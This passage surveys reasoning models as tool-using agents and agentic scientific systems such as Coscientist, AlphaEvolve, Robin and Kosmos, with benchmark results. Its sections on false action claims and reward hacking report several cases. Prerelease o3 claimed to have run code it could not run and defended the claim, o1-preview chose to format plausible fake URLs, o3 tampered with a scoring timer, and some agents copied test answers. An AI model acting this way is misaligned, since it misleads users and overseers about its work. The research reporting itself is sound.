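Training R1 to reason about mathematics did not make it much better at repairing software. It solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from SWE-bench that people checked were clear and solvable. The scaffold had fixed steps, so R1 didn't need to choose its own tools. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the result was not a large improvement on DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because the tests take a long time to run.

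In OpenAI's tests, o1 scored 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified and o3 scored 69.1%. Tool training may be one reason for the difference, but OpenAI also used about ten times as much computation for o3's reinforcement learning and let it reason for longer. Claude Opus 4, released a month later, scored 72.5% with extended thinking turned off. A model could match o3 without a long chain of thought, presumably because its other training had prepared it for such tasks.

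The interface between a model and its tools can matter more than the amount of reasoning. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) ran o1 on SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 21.0% to 29.1%. Letting it use OpenAI's built-in function calling, instead of writing commands as ordinary text, increased the high-effort score to 47.7%. On a general test of multi-turn tool calls, the same change raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%, so part of the larger gain was probably specific to that scaffold.

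Scores on customer service tasks improved much less between o1 and o3. On τ-bench, o1 scored 70.8% and o3 scored 70.4% on the shop tasks, and they scored 50.0% and 52.0% on the airline tasks. OpenAI found that the model simulating the shop customer often made mistakes, and reran those tasks with GPT-4.1 as a more reliable customer, so faults in the simulation may hide some improvement. The test also depends heavily on following a company's rules, and training a model to reason about mathematics or run code does little to improve that skill.

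### GSM-Agent

A low score on such tasks can come from bad reasoning, missing knowledge or poor use of tools. In *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) isolated tool use by hiding the facts needed to solve GSM8K problems. The model is given only the question, such as how much a person spent in total. Each fact is in a separate document, such as a receipt, among more than 32,000 others. A search returns the five closest matches, and the model can retrieve further pages. Zhu and colleagues kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved when it had all the relevant documents, so the mathematics should have been easy for the models tested.

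| Model | Accuracy | Tool calls per task | Tasks on which it found every relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.5% | 13.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 10.0 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 7.4 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 2.9 | 25% |
| Kimi K2 | 37.4% | 5.4 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 1.9 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.4% | 0.9 | 8% |

The most accurate models searched more, but when Zhu and colleagues prompted three weaker models to keep searching each time they tried to stop, the models' accuracy barely rose. Returning to an earlier topic after searching for something else seems to help more. To measure this, the researchers sorted the documents into 250 groups by meaning and matched each search to the nearest group. Models that went back to earlier groups more often were more accurate.

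Four models then received an extra tool for repeating earlier lines of search. The tool usually improved accuracy, but for two of the models, a prompt to think more worked about as well. The tool ran an ordinary search under a different name, so any benefit came from reminding the model to look again.

The best two models in the table are reasoning models that OpenAI trained to use tools, which fits the idea that this training helps. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, scored about the same as Kimi K2, which isn't one. Zhu and colleagues didn't test any model with reasoning both on and off, so differences in training data or size could explain much of the ranking. Each result also comes from only 100 tasks, which most models attempted three times.

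### Hallucinations in o3

Reasoning and tools did not make o3 more truthful in every respect. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which OpenAI (2025) published at the release, includes results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. OpenAI reports these rates:

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI attributes o3's higher error rate to the model making more claims in total, both right and wrong. This explains only part of the difference from o1. If the rates are shares of all the questions, o3 answered 92% of them and o1 answered 63%. Of the questions it answered, o3 got 36% wrong, compared with 25% for o1. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1.

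OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause. The gap was smaller on SimpleQA, a larger set of short factual questions, with hallucination rates of 51% for o3 and 44% for o1. In *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, Willison (2025) questioned whether the PersonQA result deserved its dozens of headlines, since OpenAI had shared few details of the test. He found the use of tools within the chain of thought more interesting.

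### Claims about actions that never happened

A model's false claim about its own actions can be harder to detect than other factual errors, because the user may have no record of what the model did. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, tested an early version of o3 that had no tool for running code. *Investigating truthfulness in a prerelease o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model often claimed to have run code anyway, and defended the claim when users questioned it. In one conversation, it said it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

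The researchers suggest that rewarding only correct final answers does little to train a model to admit when it can't do something. They also note that o3 had no access to its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it may have invented a plausible account. Preserving the reasoning might make such accounts more accurate and also help the model with its work.

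Earlier reasoning models behaved in similar ways. Futurism's *Scheming AI* quotes a chain of thought in which o1-preview, asked for references, noted that it "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". Halstead and Westover describe o3-mini claiming to have done work it could not do. They suggest that OpenAI's safety training, which has models reason about written policies, may have caused this, but also propose other explanations and ways to test them. Users also complained about the released o3. One user, quoted in Zvi's *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, said it tried to slip invented information into his email drafts.

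A model with tools can misuse them to get a better score. According to OpenAI's system card, METR found that o3 attempted this in about 1% of its tasks. One task was to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 tampered with the scoring, for example by changing the timer to record an implausibly short time.

### Whether reasoning training causes invented tool calls

These reports don't show that reasoning training is responsible, because the models differ from older ones in many other ways. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test. They wrote requests that required one specific tool, such as a request for the current time in a particular village, and withheld that tool. In one version, the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right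 response was to say that the request was impossible. A language model judged whether the tested model had invented a tool or used the wrong one.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to use tools through reinforcement learning, once with a requirement to reason before each call and once without. The last column gives the model's reward on ordinary tasks where the right tools were available.

| Version of the model | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Reward on ordinary tasks |
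|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The two training runs used the same data and settings, so the reasoning requirement clearly made a difference, though perhaps indirectly. The model that reasoned also learned far more about using tools, as its higher reward shows, and it may have become more likely to call a tool whether or not one was available. A better comparison would stop both runs at the same reward. However, hallucinations also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on GSM8K problems, where it had no tools.

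Qwen3 can run with thinking on or off, so the two modes can again be compared using the same parameters. With no tool available, turning thinking on raised the hallucination rate from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 5.1% to 8.8% for Qwen3-32B. With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.6% to 50.7% for Qwen3-32B. Only the 20-point increase is large, as the others amount to between 4 and 12 of 296 requests. In the irrelevant-tool test, the prompt for reasoning models also told them to think and then call functions, which may have encouraged calls.

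The effect can be very large in a small model after narrow training, and seems to be much smaller in a model that can switch its reasoning on and off. The tests also covered only single calls, whereas an agent in a longer task would usually receive an error message after calling a tool that doesn't exist, and might recover.

Telling the trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered its hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Yin and colleagues had more success training it on pairs of responses to prefer the honest one. When the right tool was missing, the preferred response admitted this, and when the tool was available, the preferred response used it. The hallucination rate with no tool fell to 55.8%, but the reward on ordinary tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. Both the hallucination rate and the reward were still higher than before any reinforcement learning. Yin and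 colleagues regard this as a trade-off between reliability and ability, but they tried only one kind of preference training, and they did not include impossible requests in the reinforcement learning and reward the model for refusing them.

### Overthinking in agents

An agent can also fail by reasoning about what a tool would return instead of calling it. Cuadron and colleagues call this overthinking. In their runs on SWE-bench Verified, some agents kept making plans and hardly acted. Others sent several commands at once without waiting to see whether the first had worked. Some stopped because they had concluded, without testing, that their fix was right or the task was hopeless.

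The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate about 3,900 runs by 19 models for overthinking, on a scale from 0 to 10. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher scores solved fewer issues. This doesn't establish that overthinking caused the failures, since being stuck may also make an agent plan for longer or give up early. Claude wasn't given the outcome of each run, but the runs could still show signs of trouble.

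Some of the results are also evidence against blaming long reasoning. o1's overthinking score was slightly higher at low effort (2.8) than at high effort (2.4), and R1 scored about the same as V3. Built-in function calling reduced o1's score from 2.4 to 1.1, and its success rate rose by more than 18 points. The main problem in these runs seems to have been a poor connection between reasoning and action, which better software or training with tools can improve.

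Cuadron and colleagues also used the ratings to choose between attempts. They ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score. This solved 27.3% of the issues for $800, while a single high-effort attempt solved 29.1% for $1,400. Choosing among three low-effort attempts solved 30.3% for $1,200. These costs appear to leave out the judge, which had to read every run. The method is best-of-N selection, and it works if the rating helps identify bad attempts, regardless of why they failed.

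In 2026, researchers were still looking for the right balance between reasoning and tool use. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) argues that agents should spend more of their effort searching during long research tasks. But too little reasoning can waste tool calls, as Sun and colleagues found when they turned off GPT-5.6-luna's reasoning.

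## How agentic scientific systems are built

Scientific research is a hard test for tool-using agents because a new question has no known answer to check their work against. An agentic scientific system consists of one or more agents that work on such a question in a loop.

1. It proposes a hypothesis, a procedure or a program. Many systems spend extra test-time compute here by sampling a lot of candidates.
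2. It plans how to test the proposal, usually after searching the literature or a manual.
3. It runs an analysis or an experiment through tool calls, though people often still do the laboratory work.
4. A program, an instrument, another model or a person checks the result.
5. The result goes into the next prompt, and the model corrects its error, refines the idea or drops it.

The best-known systems of 2023 to 2025 share this loop but differ greatly in how they check results. Error messages and measurements give a system external feedback. When its own model reviews a hypothesis without new information, the revision is closer to intrinsic self-correction, even if the scaffold runs the reviewer as a separate agent.

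### Coscientist

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system that connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment before reasoning models existed. One copy of GPT-4 acts as a planner and can write four commands. GOOGLE sends a question to a second language model that searches the web, PYTHON runs code, DOCUMENTATION finds the relevant pages of a manual, and EXPERIMENT sends code to an instrument. As in ReAct, the planner reads each result before it writes the next command.

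In the main test, Coscientist had to carry out two well-known reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. It had a set of stock solutions, a liquid-handling robot, and a heating and shaking module released after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist looked up the reaction conditions, chose the reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program used the wrong name for one of the module's functions, but it ran after Coscientist searched the manual and corrected the name. Mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, later showed that both reactions had formed the expected products.

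This is good evidence that a 2023 model could turn a short request into a working procedure. It isn't evidence of discovery, because chemists already knew both reactions, and about half the pages Coscientist retrieved were from Wikipedia. The correction also relied on a software error, the easiest kind of mistake to detect. A program can run without errors and still produce a bad experiment. In another test, Coscientist's code ran successfully at a remote laboratory, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the caffeine sample.

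During the coupling experiments, people moved the plates by hand but made no decisions. In a simpler task, though, Coscientist had to work out from light measurements which wells held red, yellow and blue liquid, and it succeeded only after people prompted it to think about how different colors absorb light.

Boiko and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could learn from experimental results. The model had up to 20 turns to find reaction conditions with a high yield, and after each turn it received the yield from a published dataset. They scored a choice with yield $y$ as

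$$\frac{y - \bar{y}}{y_{\max} - \bar{y}}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average yield in the dataset and $y_{\max}$ the highest. If the average is 40% and the maximum 90%, a choice that yields 65% scores 0.5. GPT-4's choices improved over the turns and beat those of a standard optimization method. The researchers couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had seen the datasets in training, but some of its first guesses were poor, which suggests that it hadn't memorized them.

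### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist takes a research goal from a scientist and returns a ranked list of hypotheses with proposed experiments, which people then carry out. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, built its agents from Gemini 2.0 models with different prompts. One agent generates hypotheses, another reviews them with the help of web search, and a third runs a tournament to rank them. The system can also use scientific databases and specialized models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

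In the tournament, the model compares two hypotheses at a time and picks a winner, after a simulated debate if both rank highly. Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200, on a scale that chess players use. In the standard form of this system, ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ imply that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a hypothesis with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of the time. Another agent writes improved versions of the leading hypotheses. It adds them to the tournament without deleting the originals, so a bad revision can't replace a good hypothesis. A further agent summarizes recurring criticisms and puts them in the other agents' prompts, much like Reflexion's notes.

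To measure the effect of test-time compute, Gottweis and colleagues divided the hypotheses for each of 203 research goals into ten groups, from earliest to latest. Later groups had higher Elo ratings, and the trend showed no sign of leveling off. But the ratings come from comparisons made by the system's own model, and Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that they are not based on an independent ground truth. They could rise because the hypotheses get better or because the system gets better at producing hypotheses that its model favors. Accuracy fell when Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had too many samples to choose from. Elo ratings would not reveal such a fall, because they reflect only which hypotheses the model favors.

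One of the paper's tests suggests that the reviewing agent is a weak judge of correctness. On GPQA questions, its scores had an AUC of 0.651, which means it would rate a random correct answer above a random wrong one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Web search hardly changed that figure but greatly improved the agent's judgement of novelty. The agent gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

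Experts also ranked the outputs of four AI systems for 11 research goals, without knowing which system produced each one. The AI co-scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36. Random ranking would average 2.5, so this lead is very small, and 11 goals are too few to establish it.

The laboratory results are stronger evidence. For acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, oncologists chose five existing drugs from the system's top 30 suggestions, and three inhibited leukemia cells. One of these, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial on patients with advanced disease, and the system suggested using it earlier in treatment. The researchers then asked the system for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts selected three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table shows the concentration that halved cell growth, so lower numbers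 mean a stronger effect.

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |

The paper emphasizes the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control cells, TK6. But two of the four leukemia lines were less sensitive than the control, so a dose that harmed them would probably harm healthy cells too. Experts also chose which suggestions to test. Without a comparison group of drugs oncologists picked on their own, the success rates don't show how much the system contributed.

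The AI co-scientist's most striking result was a hypothesis that matched an unpublished finding in microbiology. A research group had found out how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between bacterial species, and they asked the system to explain it. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the DNA elements use the tails of different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, as the group had found. The system couldn't have copied the unpublished experiments, although earlier papers may have pointed towards the answer. The group also gave it a question they knew had a good answer, and finding such a question is often a large part of a discovery.

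### AlphaEvolve

A program can score some proposals automatically, without a model's opinion. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced at Google DeepMind, works only on problems of this kind. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores any new version. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It takes a program from its database, along with several other successful ones as inspiration.
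2. It puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A model writes a change to the first program. Gemini 2.0 Flash makes many quick proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro makes fewer, better ones.
4. The software runs the new program and scores it, often with easy tests first so that bad programs fail cheaply.
5. The program and its score go into the database, which preserves variety as well as high scores.

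Unlike best-of-N selection, this process builds each new candidate on earlier ones. It doesn't change the models' parameters. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the discovery happens entirely at inference time.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. An algorithm of this type with $R$ multiplications corresponds to a sum

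$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r$$

Here $T$ is a fixed three-dimensional array that represents matrix multiplication. Each term on the right is a product of three vectors and stands for one multiplication. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for these vectors, rather than writing the solution directly, and the evaluator rounded their entries to whole or half numbers to rule out small numerical errors. Anyone can then verify the algorithm by adding up the terms and comparing the sum with $T$.

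An algorithm that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices using $R$ multiplications can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger $N \times N$ matrices, in a number of steps that grows as $N^{\log_4 R}$. Reducing $R$ from 49 to 48 lowers the exponent from about 2.807 to 2.792. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 14 of 54 matrix sizes and matched it for 38. On a separate set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

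The exact check shows that these results are correct, but not how new they are. Novikov and colleagues present the 4×4 algorithm as the first improvement on Strassen's in 56 years, which is true of one particular kind of algorithm. They note that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but those don't work when applied repeatedly to larger matrices. An earlier AI system had found a method with 47 multiplications that works only in arithmetic modulo 2. Mathematicians also knew of methods with exponents below 2.4, but these are impractical for matrices of ordinary size.

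Designing the scoring function also takes human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A search that keeps whatever scores highest will exploit any loophole its users leave in the scoring function, as o3 did when it changed the timer in METR's test. AlphaEvolve's researchers also got better results for some matrix sizes by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

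Some of AlphaEvolve's results are useful outside mathematics. Google Cloud reports that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and that a faster component cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Other researchers have also used the method successfully. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve an optimization program, then verified the resulting bound separately in exact arithmetic.

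### Robin

No program can score how well a drug treats an eye disease, so someone has to test the drug in the laboratory. Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), automates the reading, planning and data analysis and leaves the laboratory work to people. It uses OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini to summarize papers and write hypotheses, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare the hypotheses in pairs. Separate agents search the literature and analyze data.

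Robin started with the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and ranked 30 drugs that might do so. Researchers tested the top five on cells. One, Y-27632, worked, and Robin used the results to propose more drugs. Of the ten that researchers tested next, ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, had the largest effect.

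Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of test beads 7.5-fold, but a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The human analyst also subtracted background signal, but the paper describes that signal as minimal, so the subtraction doesn't obviously explain the gap. Robin can run ten separate analyses and look for a consensus, but the runs may share a mistake. Because both analyses found an increase, the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

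The idea was also close to earlier work. One of the papers in Robin's search had already shown that Y-27632, a drug in the same class as ripasudil, helps such cells clear debris. Other researchers had suggested this class of drugs for a different form of the disease. Ghareeb and colleagues claim that Robin was the first to propose using the class to treat the dry form by helping cells clear debris. They also call Robin the first AI system to autonomously discover and validate a new drug candidate in a loop with laboratory experiments. "Autonomously" is too strong, since people chose which drugs to test and ran the experiments. The tests used only cells, so ripasudil's effect on patients with the dry form is unknown.

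Robin almost always called its tools in the same order, so the researchers replaced the agent with a fixed sequence of steps.

### Kosmos

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, makes the analysis part of the loop much longer. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes runs of up to 12 hours in which the system writes an average of 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective. In each cycle, language-model agents carry out up to ten data analyses and literature searches. Kosmos adds summaries of their findings to a structured record, called a world model, and uses it to choose the next tasks, so no single agent has to keep the whole project in its context window.

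In one run, Kosmos used data from mice to compare brain cells that are vulnerable in Alzheimer's disease with more resilient ones. It found that a gene for a flippase, a protein that helps maintain the cell membrane, became less active with age in the vulnerable cells. It then tested whether related genes made up for the loss, but nine of them had become less active too. Kosmos concluded that the aging cells might display a chemical signal that causes immune cells to remove them. The researchers found the same pattern, though weaker, in an independent dataset. This supports the finding that gene activity changes with age, but doesn't show that the change kills the cells.

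Every statement in a Kosmos report cites a paper or the code behind it. Scientists audited 102 statements from three reports by searching the literature or doing their own analyses, without seeing the cited code or papers. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
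| Interpretation combining several results | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The sample included only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Interpretations matter most to a reader because they state what was discovered. Each discovery in a report rests on about 25 claims, and about five of them would be wrong at the overall error rate. In a heart disease study, for example, Kosmos proposed that a genetic variant disrupts a binding site for a certain regulatory molecule, but prediction databases list no such site there. The evaluators also noticed that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims.

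Seven collaborating groups estimated that the findings of a full 20-cycle run would have taken them an average of 6.1 months. Mitchener and colleagues calculated 4.1 months by allowing 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis. This assumes that a person would need to read all 1,500 papers, though an expert might skip most of them. The collaborators' estimates roughly doubled as the number of cycles quadrupled from 5 to 20.

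The Kosmos paper presents seven discoveries, three of which reproduce findings people had already made. For one of those three, the original researchers' paper was online before Kosmos ran. Kosmos didn't open that paper in its search, and a repeat run using models trained before it was published gave the same main results. Even so, data that scientists collected to study an idea may make that idea easier to find.

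People prepared the datasets for Kosmos and picked out its valuable results, work that Mitchener and colleagues describe as slow and requiring expertise. Preliminary runs for three of the discoveries gave different results when the data was prepared differently, and repeated runs may not reach the same discovery. The seven examples therefore show what Kosmos can find, but not how often a run finds something worthwhile.

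### How strong the checks are

The table orders the systems roughly from the strongest check to the weakest.

| System | Check within the loop | Check afterward | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Automatic score | Exact verification of mathematical results | Defined the problem and the score |
| Coscientist | Software errors and instrument readings | Mass spectrometry | Moved plates and gave one hint |
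| Robin | Laboratory measurements | Human analysis of the same data | Ran experiments and supplied analysis prompts |
| Kosmos | Results of its own analyses and searches | Scientists' audit and independent datasets | Prepared data and selected findings |
| AI co-scientist | Reviews and debates by its own model | Expert ratings and laboratory tests | Set goals, chose hypotheses and ran experiments |

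Extra test-time compute is more useful when results can be checked reliably and with few resources. AlphaEvolve can try thousands of programs because each failure uses only computation, and the evaluator reliably identifies the best one. Robin's check is also external, but people have to carry it out, and they tested only 15 treatments. The AI co-scientist can easily compare many hypotheses, but its judge may rank the wrong one highest, so more computation doesn't guarantee a better choice.

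The strongest checks apply to the narrowest questions. A computer can confirm that 48 multiplications are enough, but not that a change in gene activity explains why brain cells die. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* makes a similar distinction within mathematics, between discoveries with proofs that a computer can confirm and those that an expert must certify. Gottweis and colleagues suggest connecting their system to automated laboratories. Measurements could then replace some of the model's judgements, although a result in cells would not show whether a drug helps patients.

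## How much reasoning models added to scientific agents

Some scientific agents were built without reasoning models. Coscientist used GPT-4 for chemistry in 2023, a year before OpenAI released o1, and Google built the AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve on non-reasoning Gemini 2.0 models. Reasoning models may still have made the same agent designs work much better.

The most useful evidence of how much reasoning models added to scientific agents comes from experiments that change only the model and keep the tasks, scaffold and number of attempts the same. Changing only the reasoning budget is better still, because two models also differ in size, training data and price. A successful discovery can't show how much the reasoning model added, because there is rarely a matching run with an ordinary model.

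### Data analysis in ScienceAgentBench

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 102 data-analysis tasks drawn from 44 published papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geography and psychology. For each task, the agent gets an instruction and a dataset and must write one Python program. A script then runs the program and checks its output. One task is to train a model that predicts whether drugs are toxic and whether regulators approved them, with an AUC of at least 0.77. In early trials, some agents copied the correct answers from the test data instead of training a model, so the researchers replaced those answers with dummy values.

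Each model wrote its program in one pass, and separately in a self-debug scaffold, where it could run the program and fix errors.

| Model | Solved in one pass | Cost per task | Solved with self-debug | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | $0.011 | 22.6% | $0.047 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.7% | $0.017 | 32.4% | $0.057 |
| o1-preview | 34.3% | $0.221 | 42.2% | $0.636 |

Without running its code, o1-preview solved two more tasks than Claude did with self-debug, at nearly four times the cost. Self-debug added 15 tasks to Claude's total but only eight to o1-preview's, which suggests that long reasoning and error messages catch some of the same mistakes.

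The reasoning model and the self-debug scaffold don't catch all the same mistakes, though. With self-debug, both models wrote programs that ran properly on 92.2% of the tasks, yet o1-preview solved ten more. The difference must have come from errors that don't crash a program, such as processing a dataset incorrectly. This is the best sign in the experiment that the reasoning model contributed something the scaffold couldn't.

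The researchers gave every model three attempts at each task and kept the best, so these scores are closer to pass@3 than to pass@1. They also warn that the comparison with o1-preview may be unfair, because o1-preview used different sampling settings and far more computation. o1-preview is also a separate model from Claude, so the two differ in more than how long they reason.

### The same model with more reasoning

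The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results on the same benchmark that are closer to a controlled test. Several models ran in the same self-debug scaffold at two settings, the higher labeled "High", presumably for reasoning effort. The last row of the table compares a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 with R1, which was trained differently from the same base model. Costs are for the whole benchmark.

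| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.6% ($7.12) | 30.4% ($11.74) |
| o4-mini | 27.4% ($3.95) | 27.4% ($11.18) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 27.4% ($33.37) | 26.5% ($33.75) |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 15.7% ($2.09) | 23.5% ($18.24) |

With reasoning set to "High", Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved eight more tasks and cost 65% more. o4-mini, which reasons at either setting, solved no more tasks at the higher one, and its cost nearly tripled. Opus 4.1 solved one fewer task at "High", but its two runs cost almost the same, so it may hardly have reasoned more. R1 solved eight more tasks than V3 and cost almost nine times as much.

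The four comparisons on 102 tasks are evidence against the idea that a scientific agent gets steadily better as its model reasons for longer. They are too few to show that some reasoning helps and more doesn't, and a difference of eight tasks could be partly luck.

OpenAI's o3, which was trained to call tools as it reasons, had the best score on this part of the leaderboard, 33.3%. A year earlier, o1-preview had scored higher, at 42.2%, probably because Chen and colleagues kept the best of three attempts.

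### Machine learning contests in MLE-bench

Each task in ScienceAgentBench requires one program. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gave agents much longer tasks. It used 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. An agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor per contest. It earned a medal if its score would have placed in the top 10% of the original human entries in the largest contests, or the top 40% in small ones.

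Most of the runs used AIDE, a scaffold made for such contests. According to *MLE-World* (2026), AIDE has the model draft several programs, repair the ones that crash, and make one change at a time to the best working one. This gives the model external feedback throughout. AIDE then submits the program that scores highest on data held back from training, rather than relying on the model's opinion of which is best.

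| Model and scaffold | Valid submissions | Medals |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 82.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 54.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 51.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 52.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, MLAB | 44.3% | 0.8% |

In the same scaffold, o1-preview won almost twice as many medals as GPT-4o. Much of that lead came from making more valid submissions. GPT-4o won a medal with about 16% of its valid submissions. If it had made as many valid submissions as o1-preview and won medals with the same share of them, its overall medal rate would have been about 13%, which closes slightly more than half of the gap. All the agents could check whether a submission was valid before submitting it, but they often didn't, even when the prompt encouraged it. If the scaffold had required this check, a model without reasoning might have won some of these medals.

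GPT-4o could also match o1-preview by making more attempts. Its pass@6 was 17.0%, about the same as o1-preview's pass@1, though someone would still have to pick the right submission from the six. A single 100-hour attempt raised GPT-4o's score only to 11.8%. o1-preview also improved with more attempts, reaching 34.1% with eight.

Moving GPT-4o from MLAB to AIDE raised its score about elevenfold, while replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview in AIDE roughly doubled it. MLAB and OpenHands are general-purpose scaffolds, and their agents often stopped early, sometimes within minutes. AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until time ran out or it had produced 500 programs. So part of AIDE's advantage came from using test-time compute that the other scaffolds left unused.

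### Interaction budgets in Proof of Time

An agent can spend extra computation on thinking or on looking things up. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, varied the second of these. Their agents had to judge research from what was known at a cutoff date, usually January 2025, and the researchers scored the answers against what happened later. The questions fall into four groups:

- which of four new papers would collect the most citations, and how many each would get
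- which award tier a paper would reach at its conference
- what a professor would work on next
- how well a model would score on a benchmark

The agents worked offline in a sandbox with files of earlier papers, citation counts and awards, which they could search with Python and command-line tools. Each agent had to answer within 15, 30 or 50 messages. The table shows accuracy for five of the 11 models, with average tokens per run at the 15- and 50-message limits.

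| Model | 15 messages | 30 messages | 50 messages | Tokens, 15 to 50 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.2% | 44.8% | 55.8% | 2.6 to 8.9 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.7% | 55.6% | 53.6% | 2.1 to 3.2 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.7% | 28.2% | 41.2% | 2.6 to 15.0 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.9% | 25.9% | 31.0% | 2.3 to 13.6 million |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.9% | 39.3% | 40.1% | 1.5 to 2.0 million |

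All 11 models scored 12 to 29 points higher with 50 messages than with 15. The GPT models made most of their gains by 30 messages, and three models lost one or two points after that.

Part of this rise is less impressive than it looks. With 15 messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.9% on questions where random guessing would earn nearly 20%, so it must have often failed to answer at all. A tight message limit cuts models off before they finish, as did the tight token limits that Wu criticized in the s1 experiments. Gemini 3 Pro reviewed 1,759 run records for the researchers and found that 28.7% had ended at the message limit, more than half of them after going in loops.

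The benefit of tools depended heavily on the topic of the question. On questions about professors, accuracy rose from near zero without tools to about two-thirds with them. It rose by about ten points on questions about citations and hardly changed on those about awards. On questions about benchmark scores, accuracy was close to the maximum with or without tools.

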